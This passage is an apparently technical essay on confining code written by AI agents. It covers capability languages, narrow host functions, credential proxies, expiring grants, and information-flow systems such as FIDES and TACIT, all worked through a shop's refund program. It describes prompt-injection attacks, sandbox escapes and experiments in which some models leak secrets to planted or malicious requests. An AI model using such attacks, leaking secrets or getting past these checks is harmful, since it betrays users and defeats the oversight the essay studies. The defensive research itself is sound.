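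n8n's workflow editor, which runs in the user's browser, still evaluates previews with the older engine by default. This matters because another user may have written the expression. CVE-2026-86076 allowed an expression to run code in the browser of a colleague who opened the workflow. n8n recommends switching the editor to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that n8n compiles to WebAssembly, and plans to deprecate the old engine.

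### Languages designed for capabilities

Instead of checking for every bad route, a host can use a language that doesn't have them. The classic example is E, which Mark Miller and others began developing in the late 1990s. An object in E can use only the variables in the scope where a program defined it and the references that other objects send it. Other objects can send it messages but can't inspect it, and E has no global registry for looking things up. The host loads a program by evaluating its code in a scope that the host has built. An order with a hidden database connection would be safe in E, because code that holds the order can't read the connection from it.

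E never became widely used, partly because programmers had to learn a new language. Joe-E, described by Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close in a 2010 paper, is a subset of Java. A verifier rejects source code outside the subset, and the ordinary Java compiler compiles the rest. Java already prevents forged references and enforces private fields, so Joe-E mainly has to ban changeable global variables, which any code could reach without being given them, and hide library methods that would grant authority. It hides these methods by using a list of permitted ones, a process its designers call *taming*.

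Hardened JavaScript makes similar changes to a language that models write well. It came largely out of work at Agoric, a company Miller helped to found. The host sets it up like this:

```javascript
lockdown();
const table = harden({ find_orders, get_price, issue_refund });
new Compartment(table).evaluate(program);
```

`lockdown` deletes every property that isn't on a reviewed list from the built-in objects and freezes the rest. It also disables the hidden routes that let ordinary JavaScript turn text into a function with access to the host's global names. `harden` freezes the three host functions and everything a program could reach from them by following properties. A *compartment* is a separate set of global names, which here contains the frozen built-ins and the shop's three functions. The program can still follow an inheritance link from a string or a number, but the link leads only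 to frozen objects that have no access to files or accounts.

Like RestrictedPython's syntax rules, the reviewed list blocks additions to the language until someone approves them. n8n's Python checker did not block by default the attribute that Python 3.10 added to error objects.

Hardened JavaScript usually runs as a library on an ordinary engine, and a library can delete properties but not syntax. To stop programs from loading modules with a dynamic `import`, the library searches their text for that construct and rejects any program that contains it. In 2023 its maintainers fixed this search because it missed one way of writing the construct, which could give a program access to the host's modules. An engine with built-in support for compartments doesn't need the search.

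Even with Hardened JavaScript, the host has to freeze or copy whatever `find_orders` returns, since `harden` freezes the function but not its later results. A program in a compartment can also loop forever and block the host, so it should run in a separate process with a time limit.

### Can anyone restrict a full language safely?

Stinner's experience with pysandbox led many Python developers to conclude that nobody can restrict a full language from the inside, and the records of smolagents and n8n support them. Borkent's *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* supports them too. Borkent maintains SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure that lets the host list the permitted functions and classes. By default, it doesn't allow programs to read files. But on a JavaScript host, a few basic functions that SCI permits can read or write any property of a JavaScript value, which lets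 a program reach the host's runtime. The warning doesn't apply to SCI on the Java virtual machine, where most people use it as a sandbox. This suggests that the danger comes more from the host's objects than from whitelisting itself, though it doesn't prove that the Java version is safe.

Designers of capability languages reply that these projects left the underlying objects unchanged. pysandbox, smolagents' local executor and n8n's old engine all let a program hold real objects of the host language and then tried to recognise every dangerous use. Joe-E and Hardened JavaScript change which references exist or which ones a program can follow. In the terms used above, they make f smaller, and the checker no longer has to find every path through R. Scala's safe mode takes the same approach with the compiler's help.

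Repy shows that something similar is possible with Python. It checks a program's syntax and supplies a table of functions, but Cappos and colleagues did not consider this a sufficient boundary because the program and the host would still share objects, so they added the copying and the contracts. They also moved much of the standard library out of the trusted code, so that a bug in the code for storing objects, for example, gives an attacker no new powers. When they wrote the paper, Repy had been running for 20 months on a research network of donated machines, which had grown to thousands of machines.

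The reply is right that "never" is too strong, because the failures of checkers over unchanged objects are weak evidence about a language whose objects were redesigned. But the evidence in favour of such languages is weaker than it looks. A lack of published escapes from Joe-E or Repy may only reflect that far fewer attackers have had a reason to break them than to break n8n. A redesigned language also still depends on its interpreter, so Stinner's objection to the amount of C code in CPython still applies to Repy. Nor can a developer get these properties by imitating such a language. Python has no widely used equivalent of `lockdown`, and a team that tries to write one for the shop will probably repeat much of what happened to pysandbox.

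The developer of the refund program can avoid the dispute by using an engine that never contained the dangerous objects. In Starlark, CEL or Monty, a string has a fixed set of operations, and none of them gives access to the interpreter's internals as long as the interpreter is correct. The host functions should still return only plain data. If the shop needs full JavaScript, an isolate that receives only copied data is the better-tested choice. Hardened JavaScript can then separate programs or libraries that must share memory inside the isolate.

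## Designing the functions a program is granted

Even if an engine closes every indirect route, the accounts remain exposed through the functions the host grants on purpose. Pydantic guarantees that code in Monty "reaches nothing you did not hand it", but not that the functions the host grants are safe. A host function runs with the host's full authority on arguments from an unreviewed program. In the shop, `issue_refund` can move as much money as the payment service allows, so the damage a hostile program can do depends mostly on how the developer writes that function.

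### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that misuses its authority on behalf of a caller who doesn't have that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the problem to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could specify a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user specified the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the records.

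Hardy thought that checking the file name would have been a poor fix. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and blocking the whole directory would also stop people who have legitimate access to it. Tymshare kept refining its rules for opening a file until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both its user and its own permission, and a file name doesn't show which should apply. With capabilities, the user must already hold a reference to the output file and pass it to the compiler, which uses a separate reference for its statistics and so has no file name to check.

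A host function, like the compiler, has authority that the program calling it lacks, and it receives names from that program. Suppose the shop grants `fetch(url)` so that programs can look up prices on a supplier's website. The host makes the requests from inside the shop's network, so a program can also use it to reach an internal server that outsiders can't. Similarly, `read_file(path)` could return the configuration file that contains the payment key. Each function takes one line of the allowlist, but together they restore most of the network and file access that the engine had removed.

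Pydantic's *Host Functions* distinguishes `read_customer(id)`, which is a tool, from `read_file(path)`, which in effect gives access to the filesystem. Functions that accept part of a database query or a shell command are similarly broad. But even a narrow function can be a confused deputy, for example if a program working for one customer calls `read_customer` with another customer's ID.

### A narrow function or a filtered interface

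*Attenuation* means wrapping a capability so that the holder gets a narrower version of it. A developer can do this by filtering requests to a general interface, or by writing a new function that can do only what the task needs.

Filters are quick to write. An example in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) intercepts every web request from a sandbox, forwards those that use the GET method, which is meant for reading, and refuses the rest. But some services also change data in response to GET, and others require a different method even for a search, so whoever writes the filter has to know how each service behaves.

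Varda and colleagues prefer narrow functions for this reason. A filter "must fully interpret the meaning of every API call" to decide correctly, and an HTTP request has many headers and parameters, any of which could matter. Suppose the shop's payment service accepts refunds and payouts at the same address and uses a field in the request to tell them apart. A filter that checks only the address lets both through. `issue_refund` can't make a payout, because its code never builds that request.

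The developer has to write and maintain a wrapper for each operation, but the model needs fewer tokens to read the wrapper's description. Varda and colleagues make an exception for well-known web interfaces that the model has seen in training, and for libraries that make their own requests.

### Wrappers and handles in place of real objects

Monty's object wrappers expose nothing by default, so they can keep secrets from a program. Pydantic's *Host Objects* gives the example of a configuration object with a setting called `retries` and a secret called `api_key`, where the host lists only `retries`. A program that tries to read `api_key` gets the same error as for an attribute that doesn't exist. The program can assign new values to attributes, but this changes only its own copy. Developers can write `'all'` instead of a list, which exposes every attribute whose name doesn't start with an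 underscore, including `api_key` and any secrets added later.

The host can also keep the object and give the program only a *handle*, a short label that refers to it. Suppose the host makes a table for each run that maps `"order-1"`, `"order-2"` and `"order-3"` to the customer's three orders. The handles don't need to be secret, because any other label the program guesses has no entry in the table. The program can therefore refer only to what it may use, which is what Hardy wanted for the compiler.

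### Directories opened once

The refund program doesn't need files, but a program that analyses a sales report does. Checking file paths as text is error-prone. Pydantic's *Filesystem Access* warns that a test for whether a path starts with `/data` also accepts `/database`. A path can also leave the permitted directory through `..` or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). Even a correct check can become wrong if something replaces a directory with a link before the host reads the file.

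Monty lets the host *mount* a directory, which the program then sees under a path the host chooses. The host opens the directory once, when mounting it, and performs every later operation relative to that open directory. According to Pydantic's *monty fs*, the operating system enforces the boundary, "not path arithmetic" in the host. Some legitimate links fail because Monty refuses any link with an absolute target, even one that points back inside the mount.

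By default, Monty keeps a program's writes in memory and discards them afterwards. A host can let a program write to the real directory, but Pydantic warns that the host must then treat those files as untrusted and never run them. A host can easily run one by accident, since Python and many developer tools automatically load files with certain names. A program that can write to a directory where the host looks for modules could leave code there that later runs with the host's full authority.

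### Credentials that the program never holds

As with other bindings, the host should keep the payment key that `issue_refund` needs. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Anthropic rebuilt a product to work this way. At first, Claude's generated code ran in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but objected that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which might stop being true as models improve. It now keeps the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the right credentials and contacts the service.

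Proxies can do the same for ordinary web requests. Docker gives the sandbox a placeholder key, and a proxy on the host overwrites the authentication header as the request leaves. Cloudflare's proxy can choose the key based on which sandbox sent the request, so two customers' programs can make the same request with different credentials. The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before adding a key to it, so Cloudflare creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox.

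Cloudflare also considers short-lived tokens, which a program obtains by proving its identity. These do less damage if they leak, but many services don't support them, so developers often have to build the token exchange themselves.

Hiding a key prevents a program from stealing it, but not from using it. If a proxy adds the payment key to every request for the payment service, the program can make any request the key permits, which makes the proxy another confused deputy. The shop therefore needs a narrow refund function as well as a hidden key.

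### The refund function in code

The host creates the three functions anew for each program, after the customer has logged in:

```python
def make_tools(customer, run_limit=10_000):      # amounts in cents
    orders = {o.id: o for o in db.orders(customer, last_days=14)}
    left, paid = run_limit, {}

    def find_orders():
        return [{"id": o.id, "item": o.item, "days_old": o.days_old,
                 "price_paid": o.price_paid} for o in orders.values()]

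    def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
        nonlocal left
        if type(order_id) is not str or type(amount) is not int:
            raise TypeError("need an order id and whole cents")
        if order_id not in orders:
            raise ValueError("no such order")
        if order_id in paid:
            return paid[order_id]
        if not 0 < amount <= min(orders[order_id].price_paid, left):
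            raise ValueError("amount not allowed")
        left -= amount
        paid[order_id] = payments.refund(
            order_id, amount, once_key="price-drop-" + order_id)
        return paid[order_id]

    return {"find_orders": find_orders, "get_price": get_price,
            "issue_refund": issue_refund}
```

The customer number comes from the login session, not the program, so `find_orders` takes no argument and the first line of the refund program becomes `for order in find_orders():`. The function returns four plain fields per order and leaves out the delivery address and card details. `issue_refund` looks up orders in the same table, so another customer's order produces the same error as one that doesn't exist. A program can't use the error to find out which order numbers are real.

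The amount has to be a positive whole number of cents, because a negative refund might charge the customer. It also can't exceed the price paid or what remains of the run's $100 limit, which is stored in `left`. The function subtracts the amount from `left` before it contacts the payment service. A failed refund therefore uses up some of the limit, but two overlapping refunds can't both spend the same money.

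`once_key` makes the function safe to repeat. The payment service issues one refund per key, and the key depends only on the order, so a second call for the same order pays nothing, even in a later run. Some services delete old keys, so the shop should also keep its own permanent record. If the host saves paused programs, Pydantic recommends making every host function safe to repeat, because a program saved during a call makes that call again when the host restores it after a restart. The restart also erases `left` and `paid`, which exist only in the host's memory, so a shop that saves programs has to store them in its database.

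Monty pauses at every call, which also lets the host log or delay the call. If a manager has to approve large refunds, the host should get that approval before it runs `issue_refund`. The function then checks the order after the wait, so it can detect whether staff have already refunded it.

### What the worst program can cost

Suppose the customer bought three items in the last 14 days, for $200, $80 and $45. Only the $200 item has become cheaper, by $12, so the correct refund is $12. The table shows how much a hostile program could pay instead as the developer adds each check, assuming the payment service makes no checks beyond honouring `once_key`.

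| Check added | Most that one program can pay | Most that repeated messages can get |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| This customer's orders only | No limit | No limit |
| At most the price paid | No limit, by repeating calls | No limit |
| One refund per order | $325 | $325 |
| $100 per run | $100 | $225 |
| At most the actual price drop | $12 | $12 |

Binding the function to one customer protects other customers' orders but doesn't limit the refund amount. Capping the amount has little effect unless the developer also prevents repeated refunds. With the $100 limit and only one refund allowed per order, a customer who sends several messages can get at most $100 for the first item and the full price of the other two.

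The code above includes every check but the last. To add that one, the host has to look up the current price itself, and then it no longer needs an amount from the program. It can offer `refund_price_drop(order_id)`, which a program can use only to pay customers what the shop owes them. But this function serves only one policy. If the shop also wants to pay small goodwill refunds, it needs another function. The model's judgement will affect the amount again there, so the $100 limit is useful.

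A limit per run doesn't limit the total over many runs. If an attacker with many accounts, or a hostile model, made all 10,000 programs in a day pay $100 each, the shop would lose $1 million. The host therefore also needs a daily limit for the whole shop. A limit of $20,000 would cap the daily loss at that amount, though customers with valid claims would have to wait once it was reached.

### How long a grant should last

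The refund functions exist for one short run, but a coding agent may work for hours and need a particular file for only a few minutes. In Cloudflare's example of a grant that ends early, the host lets a sandbox contact GitHub and npm, a library of JavaScript packages, while it installs what the task needs, then shuts off web access before the agent starts work.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies access that remains after the need for it has passed. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and enforces a contract written before the task starts. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second file. The contract opens the first file from the start and lists the second as available on request. Access then works as follows:

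1. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and, if it matches, issues a handle that works only for that file and that kind of access.
2. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
3. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle. It disappears from the agent's options, and any attempt to reuse it fails.

The agent can't end or extend a grant by claiming to have finished. PORTICO relies only on the result of a test it started itself, an event from the surrounding workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person.

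Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawal by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to read a file again after the grant should have ended, the comparison version allowed it in all 10 runs and PORTICO in none. The comparison version also allowed all six of the agent's scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while PORTICO allowed none. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they show that PORTICO works as intended but not how often old grants cause harm in practice.

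Agents finished fewer tasks with PORTICO. On 37 small coding tasks with five runs each, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. When agents couldn't request more access, success fell to 21%, so a narrow list needs a way to expand. In additional tests on real open-source projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave no way to renew it, and some agents didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract. That work is easier to justify for a team that runs the same task thousands of times than for a developer who gives an agent a different job every hour.

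### Letting a model write the grants

CapScope checks coding agents' tool calls against permissions that a model predicts for each task, so it needs no handwritten contract. Bouras and colleagues define each capability as a pair Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments. A tool call is allowed only if the agent holds a capability with the right effect type whose test accepts the arguments. For a file, φ checks whether the path lies inside a given directory after the host resolves `..` and links. For a command, φ splits compound commands into their parts and requires each part to match a permitted program and its first arguments.

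Capability A is narrower than capability B if both have the same effect type and B accepts every argument that A accepts. Ordinary code can check this for directories and command lists, which is how CapScope enforces its limit on delegated permissions. Most of the checks in `issue_refund` can be written as a capability with the effect type "refund" and a φ that accepts (order, amount) if the order belongs to the customer and the amount is between zero and the price paid. The $100 limit can't be, because it depends on earlier calls and φ checks only the current one.

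CapScope's main advantage is that each agent gets its own capabilities. Repairing a program requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the whole task must grant that permission to every agent, including the one that only runs tests and may read hostile text in their output. Of the three baselines, a single policy tailored to the task did best, but the planted action still took place in 33 of 75 runs. A general denylist made almost no difference, with the action taking place in 46 of 75 runs, compared with 47 under no policy. Under CapScope, the model attempted the action in 34 runs and succeeded in three, so most of the protection came from the check rather than from fewer attempts.

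With this protection, runs took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 without any policy, partly because agents kept repeating calls that CapScope had refused. In two runs the repair failed because the predicted limit left out a permission the task needed.

If a model writes its own grants, an attacker who can steer the model may be able to steer the grants too. CapScope partly avoids this by fixing the overall limit before any agent reads the project's files. But agents request permissions for their helpers later, after they may have read hostile text. Bouras and colleagues attribute the three successful attacks to grants that were wider than the subtask needed or that the injected text had influenced.

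Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) answer the objection more directly in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. Their system, IntentCap, lets a language model propose a short-lived grant, called a *lease*, but they assume that an attacker may control that model completely. A deterministic checker, ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input, decides whether to accept the lease.

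The checker relies on where each part of the lease came from. IntentCap distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and data the agent encounters while working. Each field of a lease may take its value from only one of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in the project `org/proj`. The project name must come from the user's request, while the text of the report may come from the PDFs. If hidden text in a PDF names another project, the model may propose a lease for it, but the checker refuses it because that name is not in the user's request. A lease can only narrow what the user authorised, and one for creating a report expires after a single use.

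Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. The checker's ability to refuse unsafe actions therefore depends mostly on the source labels, and a labelling mistake could be as serious as a mistake in the checker. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it, or measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish and how much delay the checks add.

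The checker answers the objection well when a grant exceeds the user's authority or takes a value from the wrong source, because code can detect both without trusting the model. It can't determine whether a grant within those bounds is wider than the task needs. If a user authorises a whole directory, a lease for the whole directory passes, even if the task concerns one file. The checker also doesn't check whether several harmless grants add up to a leak. Preventing that requires control over how data moves between them.

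IntentCap also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a developer instructing a coding agent. At the shop, the person writing the request may be the attacker, and "refund me $500" states their intent clearly. The login session should therefore determine which orders a program can refund, and the shop's rules should determine how much. `make_tools` already takes both from the host, so no model has to write a grant for the refund program.

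## Controlling what permitted functions can do together

The refund program has little to leak, because its three functions give it only the customer's own orders and public prices. Suppose the shop now wants to offer goodwill discounts and grants two more functions. `get_cost(item)` returns what the shop paid its supplier, which is confidential, and `send_message(text)` writes to the logged-in customer. Both are narrow, and there is a good reason to list each of them. But a program can combine them:

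```python
cost = get_cost("lamp")
send_message("This lamp cost us " + str(cost))
```

An allowlist determines which functions a program may call, but not where their results may go. A sandbox around the whole process doesn't control this either. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may read a private file through one permitted call and contact its cloud-hosted model through another, so the leak never crosses the sandbox's boundary. Shortening the list doesn't always help. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a web page, which is harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A network allowlist has to permit or refuse the site in advance, so it is either insecure or too strict.

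*Information-flow control* restricts the data instead. A system can enforce it with labels that it tracks while the program runs, or with types that a compiler checks beforehand.

### Labels that travel with the data

In a run-time system, every value carries a *label*. One part of the label records who may read the value (confidentiality), and the other records whether the value came from a trusted source (integrity). *SPA* (2026) traces the two parts to the Bell–LaPadula and Biba security models of the 1970s.

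*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Labels have an order, ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. For example, public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. The *join* of two labels, *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that data with either label may flow to. A function call's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the function reads.

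If a confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the sets. A system can send a value with readers S to recipients R only if every member of R is also in S. For the two lines above, this works as follows:

1. `get_cost` returns a number with the readers {staff}.
2. The text "This lamp cost us " is a constant in the program, so anyone may read it.
3. The joined text gets the intersection of the two sets, which is {staff}.
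4. `send_message` would deliver the text to the customer, who isn't in {staff}, so the system refuses the call.

Integrity labels work similarly. A delivery note typed by a customer is untrusted, and so is any number the program extracts from it. If `issue_refund` requires trusted arguments, the program can't use that number as the amount.

These rules follow data that the program copies or computes, but a program can also reveal a secret by acting differently depending on it, which is called an *implicit flow*. For example, it might send the constant text "Sorry, no discount" only if the lamp cost more than $30. The call passes because the text is public, but the customer learns something about the cost. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that explicit flows obey the policy. They considered a stricter guarantee, *non-interference*, under which secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe.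 Enforcing this at run time would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible call after the agent had read anything secret.

### When the model reads labelled data

A label system can track a value through ordinary operations such as addition, but not through a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a model's output has to carry the labels of everything in its input, because nobody can yet tell which parts of the input influenced the output. If a refund program returns an untrusted delivery note to the model, everything the model writes afterward is also labeled untrusted, including its next program.

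Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also query a second model, which has no tools, about the contents and limit the answer to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence actions even if the source was untrusted. The policy also needs to limit the number of questions, since ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

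FIDES stopped all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the data agents read, when given suitable policies. With the policies on, FIDES running GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a simpler label system, and 16% more when running o1. Both models date from 2024, but the way FIDES blocks calls doesn't depend on the model.

### Capture sets: the compiler follows the capabilities

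In TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), Odersky and colleagues use Scala to confine agents. The agent writes Scala programs, and the compiler checks each one in full before any of it runs. TACIT tracks the capabilities that code can use, rather than labelling data.

A type in Scala normally describes a value's form, such as a number or a text. With an extension called *capture checking*, it also lists the capabilities that the value holds on to. This list is the *capture set*. If `f` is a file handle, a function that writes a text to the file has this type:

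```scala
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes a `String`, returns nothing useful (`Unit`) and may use `f`. Capture sets pass from one value to another, so a logger that writes to `f` also has `f` in its set. The set must include every capability the function uses, and may include others it never uses. A function with an empty set is *pure*, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> String`. A program can use a pure function wherever the host allows an impure one, but not the other way round.

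TACIT puts confidential data in a wrapper called `Classified`, which gives the agent no method for taking the data out. The agent can process the data with the wrapper's `map` method, which applies a function to it and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions, which can't leak the data because sending a message, writing a file and printing all require a capability, and a pure function holds none.

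Suppose the shop keeps its supplier costs in a protected file, with one item per line. TACIT accepts this program, which counts the items:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val costs = readClassified("/shop/secret/costs.txt")
  println(costs.map(text => text.count(_ == '\n')))
}
```

The function inside `map` only counts line breaks, so its capture set is empty. The next program tries to send the costs to a partner's server, which the shop has approved for other purposes:

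```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val costs = readClassified("/shop/secret/costs.txt")
  requestNetwork(Set("partner.example")) {
    costs.map(text => httpPost("https://partner.example/in", text))
  }
}
```

The program is allowed to read the file and contact the server. But `httpPost` uses the network capability, which puts that capability in the capture set of the function inside `map`, and the compiler requires that set to be empty. The compiler reports a type mismatch, and none of the program runs, so the file isn't read either. In tests, the compiler rejected agents' programs for the same reason when code inside `map` would have printed a GitHub key or written protected text to a file.

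The wrapper also blocks the implicit flow that Costa and colleagues leave unblocked. A program can compute whether the lamp cost more than $30, but the result is a wrapped true or false. The program can't branch on that result outside `map`, and code inside `map` can't send anything.

### Capabilities that end with their block

In both programs, the file capability exists only between the braces after `requestFileSystem`. If a program tries to keep it by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the program. That function's capture set would include the file capability, and the type of the block's result can't include a capability created inside the block. TACIT's compiler thus establishes before the program runs that no handle survives, whereas PORTICO, which withdraws a coding agent's file access when its tests pass, has to refuse old handles at run time.

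Some checks still happen at run time. The compiler can't determine whether a path the program computes lies inside `/shop`, so the library checks it when the program opens the file. The library also checks network hosts and external commands against their allowlists.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that would make these types unreliable. For example, a program could use an unchecked cast to label a function as pure even though it uses the network, and the compiler would accept it. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in *safe mode*, a restricted form of the language. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, this mode bans unchecked casts and pattern matches, reflection, a module of unsafe operations, and annotations that turn off checks. It also requires capture checking, including tracking of changes to stored data, and lets programs use global objects only if those objects are safe.

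A library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe` to make it available even though it uses banned features internally. Scala's example is an email function that asks the user before sending. The compiler doesn't verify that the module is safe, so people have to review the code in every module marked this way. `@rejectSafe` hides individual members of a module that is otherwise available. The restrictions don't apply to objects that the host passes to a program as capabilities, so the host's developer still has to design their functions carefully.

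Safe mode allows exceptions because almost any operation can cause one, as division by zero does. An exception that occurs only for certain secrets would reveal something about them. The host can contain exceptions by turning each one into an ordinary value and wrapping it like any other. In TACIT's AgentDojo tests, an error inside `map` left the user with an empty result and no explanation, so the model was instructed to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead.

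These features are new. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, but the Scala project describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable". In 2026, VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction* said that safe mode was available only in nightly builds of the compiler.

### Two output channels

An agent needs the output of its programs, and a user may want to see results that the agent shouldn't. TACIT's `println` therefore writes to a normal channel, which goes back to the agent's model, and a secure channel, which goes only to the user's terminal. Ordinary values look the same on both. For the program that counts the items, the user sees the number, while the model receives `Classified(****)`.

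The wrapped value stays available in later turns, so if the user asks a follow-up question, the agent can write another program that uses the value without seeing it. For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a contract, the program can pass wrapped text to a separate model that the host trusts, and the answer comes back wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time labels can't protect data across turns, because a value loses its label once it enters the conversation as ordinary text. The objection is fair for systems that label only values in programs. FIDES avoids this problem by labeling the conversation too, but that label may become too restrictive.

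TACIT's secure channel assumes that the user is entitled to see the secrets. The shop's users are its customers, so printing supplier costs to this channel would show them the data the wrapper is meant to protect. The shop would have to connect the channel to its staff instead or remove it.

### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections each, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes in code comments, while others imitated system messages or supplied Scala code for reading the secrets. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker, asking for secrets directly in five and using a pretext, such as an emergency password change, in six.

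Two models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, each went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as leak-free if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Leak-free trials | Each model, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain text | MiniMax M2.5, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
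| Malicious requests | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Total | 131 (100%) | 129 (98.5%) | 120 (91.6%) |

The wrapper didn't prevent useful work. Under injection, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain text, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with wrapped secrets and 88.3% with plain text. Odersky and colleagues think their setup may explain Sonnet's lower figure, since Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The difference is therefore weak evidence that wrapping improves performance.

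The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of trials. MiniMax leaked secrets in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests, but these made up only a twelfth of its trials. If half of the trials had been malicious, its plain-text score would have been about 62% instead of 91.6%.

The two leaks show that a model's training can't be the only protection, but eleven requests are too few to measure how often a model leaks. Nothing leaked when the secrets were wrapped, yet that sample alone is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 24% for such requests at 95% confidence. The argument about pure functions is a stronger reason to trust TACIT, and the trials mainly confirm that the implementation follows it. The trials used programs written by models that had been asked for secrets, not by an expert searching for a flaw in the compiler.

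The 120 injections are even weaker evidence about the types, since Sonnet also resisted all of them with plain text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) dealt with this problem by making the attacks succeed against the model. In its system, ELBA, the model writes Haskell, a language whose types show what effects a program can have. The compiler ensures that every effect goes through LIO, an existing library that checks labels at run time. When an agent reads an outsider's message, its privileges drop to the outsider's.

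Four newer models resisted all 105 standard attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even without these rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed ELBA so that a subagent reading planted text received that text as its only instructions. In 735 runs per model, 114 to 310 attacks then succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them. The rules also blocked legitimate work, so the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

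### What writing typed programs costs

Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls, because a model that writes poor Scala would gain little from a safe compiler. They tested three models on τ²-bench's simulated customer service tasks for airlines and retail, with ten runs per task. The typed programs did better in all six comparisons. The gain was smallest for DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, from 57.8% to 58.6%, and largest for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks, from 53.3% to 57.0%.

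On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance.

The gains of 0.8 to 3.7 points don't show that tracking capabilities helps. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured results and clear error messages but didn't test untyped programs, so part of the improvement may come from having models write programs, typed or not. The functions in the airline and retail tests also returned ordinary rather than wrapped data. The results therefore show that models can write this kind of Scala, but not how well they work with information they can't see.

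Between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed at least one retry, depending on the model and the domain, and those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. At the shop's 10,000 programs a day, 32 to 793 would need correcting. One recurring error was failing to double the dollar sign in Scala's text templates, where a single dollar sign introduces a variable. This error would be especially common at a shop because its programs often include prices.

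Compiling usually takes less than a second. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the descriptions of the airline and retail functions take a few hundred lines each. Someone who understands capture checking has to write the reusable part, which may be the larger obstacle for a small team.

### LACUNA: the scope is the permission set

TACIT gives an agent a library and a place to run programs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper from May by members of the same group, put the request to the model inside the host's own code:

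```scala
def refundDue(order: Order, price: Int): Int =
  agent[Int]("refund under the 14-day rule, in cents")
```

When execution reaches the `agent` call, the model writes code that should produce an `Int`, a whole number. The compiler checks this code as if a developer had typed it at that point in the file. The code may use `order`, `price` and any other name visible there, so that scope is the permission set. If `issueRefund` isn't visible, the code can't call it. To also limit effects and data flow, the developer has to turn on capture checking, and Zhao and colleagues recommend adding safe mode.

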